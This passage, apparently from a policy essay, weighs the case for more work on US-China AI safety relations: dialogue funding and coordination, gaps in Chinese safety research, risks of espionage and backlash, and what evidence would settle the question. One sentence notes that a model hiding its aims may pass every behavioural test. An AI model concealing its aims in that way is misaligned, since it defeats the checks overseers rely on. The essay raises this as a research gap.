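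Money for meetings is probably the easiest shortage to fix. Founders Pledge estimates that a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, mostly for the venue and for briefings before and after. If all 12 dialogues met twice a year, they would cost $2.4 million to $7.2 million, not counting permanent staff. A few donors could pay for that. Nobody has published how much funders spend in total, so it is hard to say how far short they fall. Organisers may need longer funding commitments more than larger ones, because people who meet repeatedly are more likely to get beyond prepared statements and speak frankly.

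Better coordination among the 12 existing dialogues might also do more good than starting new ones. Organisers only occasionally compare notes. If they did so regularly, they could check whether Chinese participants were giving the same account in different meetings, and whether a surprising claim had a second source. A small team that collected findings from all 12 and passed them to officials would probably add more than another dialogue.

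China also needs more safety researchers, in some areas more than others. Concordia AI describes strong Chinese work on robustness (how well models withstand attempts to make them misbehave) and growing attention to tests for power-seeking and chemical or biological misuse. There seems to be less work on understanding what happens inside frontier models. That gap could matter a great deal for loss of control, because a model that hides its aims may pass every test of its behaviour.

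Foreigners have difficulty supporting AI safety work in China. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is among the most active Chinese institutions in international safety work, but it is under US trade restrictions. Safety researchers who join Chinese companies might make the companies' models safer, or might mainly help the companies catch up. The same is true of researchers who join American companies, but those who join Chinese companies could also have trouble getting a security clearance or working with American partners later.

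Finally, there are too few plans that officials could use at short notice. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls the 2024 Geneva talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of what to discuss. Trump promised "joint guardrails" without giving details, which created a similar risk for the Miami summit.

Several people have done part of the preparation for a US-China agreement on AI. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries to find where their positions overlap. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, suggests a working group that begins by sharing information on a few narrow risks, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. These are agendas for talks, but a president who wants an agreement within weeks needs a draft text. The most detailed draft, from MIRI, is much stricter than either government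 would accept. A page of modest commitments, with agreed Chinese and English wording, would be more useful if a chance to negotiate came suddenly.

### Could more work achieve little, or do harm?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks US-China relations allow little more than September's summit produced. If he is right, extra experts would mostly write proposals that nobody adopts. According to VOA, he still thinks dialogue could help the two governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other.

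Former negotiators tend to share his caution. Kimmel asked people who had taken part in official US-China talks under Obama, Trump and Biden to rate 12 possible topics for an AI dialogue, and put the same questions to people in Track 2 work on AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former negotiators gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

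The negotiators are probably biased towards pessimism because they have watched many talks fail, including some on subjects with little in common with AI. Those who organise dialogue probably lean towards optimism, since people who expect it to fail rarely spend years organising it. The negotiators' view probably deserves more weight on what governments will sign in the next year or two, but it is a weaker guide to what governments might do after a serious accident.

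Experts also depend on officials who are willing to listen. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration took less interest in Track 2 than earlier ones had. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who takes part in a dialogue on economics and AI, said that these meetings can gain time and do preparatory work but cannot replace leadership from the two governments.

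80,000 Hours itself expects the typical person in this field to have little impact. Making a large difference would require four conditions: the person is in the right position at the right time, they have the judgement to use it well, AI turns out to be as important as expected, and the problem is one that people could solve but would not solve anyway. If each condition had an independent 50% chance, all four would hold about 6% of the time. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how the work can be a good bet for society even if most of the people who do it make little difference.

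Some of this work could make matters worse. One person told Founders Pledge that certain dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from Chinese intelligence. Organisers accept some spies because their reports may reassure Beijing faster than a diplomat would. But a participant could also reveal what a secret model can do, a danger that IAPS raises, or could believe an exaggerated claim about Chinese progress and repeat it in Washington, which would increase the fear the dialogue was meant to reduce.

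Former American officials argue in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for American officials to take part, but it also gives Beijing a reason to be careful about what it says, which limits what either side can learn.

Beijing could also use talks to gain time or to look responsible while changing nothing. American critics of engagement point to earlier promises that China was slow to carry out. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. Neither trusted the other to judge whether a theft had that purpose, and the agreement soon broke down. The critics are right that a vague promise can be worse than none if it leads Washington to relax. That is a reason to make promises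 that each side can check, which take more expertise to write.

A successful agreement could also backfire. Big, showy deals may provoke a backlash under the next American administration, and gradual progress on less sensitive subjects would be a better approach, according to an essay in a May 2026 collection from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP 2026). The essay is about relations in general, but an AI agreement that looked like a favour to Beijing could easily provoke a similar backlash.

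Well-meaning outsiders can do damage inside China as well. The older guide from 80,000 Hours advises against building a mass movement there, because first impressions are hard to change and an organisation that the government blacklists may never recover. Translation is also difficult, and one possible Chinese term for "existential risk" is very close to the name of a computer game. These risks are a better argument for patient work by people who know the country than for doing nothing.

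The events of 2026 may also have made the old complaint out of date. AI is now on the agenda when the two presidents meet, and a Treasury secretary runs the dialogue. Brookings, which had been holding quiet meetings with Tsinghua, scheduled a public online discussion for 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). One more person trying to persuade leaders to talk about AI is now less useful than in 2021. But the official talks need people to prepare agendas, translate technical terms, staff the incident channel and explain test results to negotiators, so people who can do these jobs are more useful than they were when there were no official talks.

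### What evidence would settle the question?

The case for more work depends on how much US-China relations affect AI development, how few people already work on them, and how much difference extra work would make. If one of these factors is close to zero, the others can't make up for it. For example, if experts can't influence either government, it doesn't matter that the field is small.

The importance of relations is the best supported of the three. Fear of China gives Americans an argument against limits on their own companies, and an AI accident could be mistaken for an attack. Relations would look less important if the US restrained its companies without waiting for China, or if several AI incidents spread from one country to the other and officials resolved them calmly. They would look more important if Congress rejected a safety law mainly because of China.

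How neglected the problem is would be the easiest thing to measure. A researcher could spend a few months asking governments, companies, universities and think tanks in both countries how many people spend at least half their time on it, and asking funders what they pay for. The survey would need to separate people who study how to beat China from those who study how to reduce shared risks. It should also count technical staff in government separately, because many more scholars would not make up for a lack of people on a dialogue team who can test a model.

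The most uncertain question is whether extra effort changes anything, and the official dialogue will provide some of the first good evidence. If the guardrails Trump promised use definitions or proposals that experts have already worked out, the years of unofficial meetings will have had a visible effect. If the talks stall because officials can't answer each other's technical questions, more trained staff could help. If both governments send capable teams with an agreed agenda and still refuse to share anything useful, McGuire's view of the limits will look right, and adding people will do little until the politics change.

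So far, the evidence of neglect is strongest for government technical staff and for short agreements that are ready to sign. The case for new dialogues is weakest, since at least a dozen dialogues already exist.
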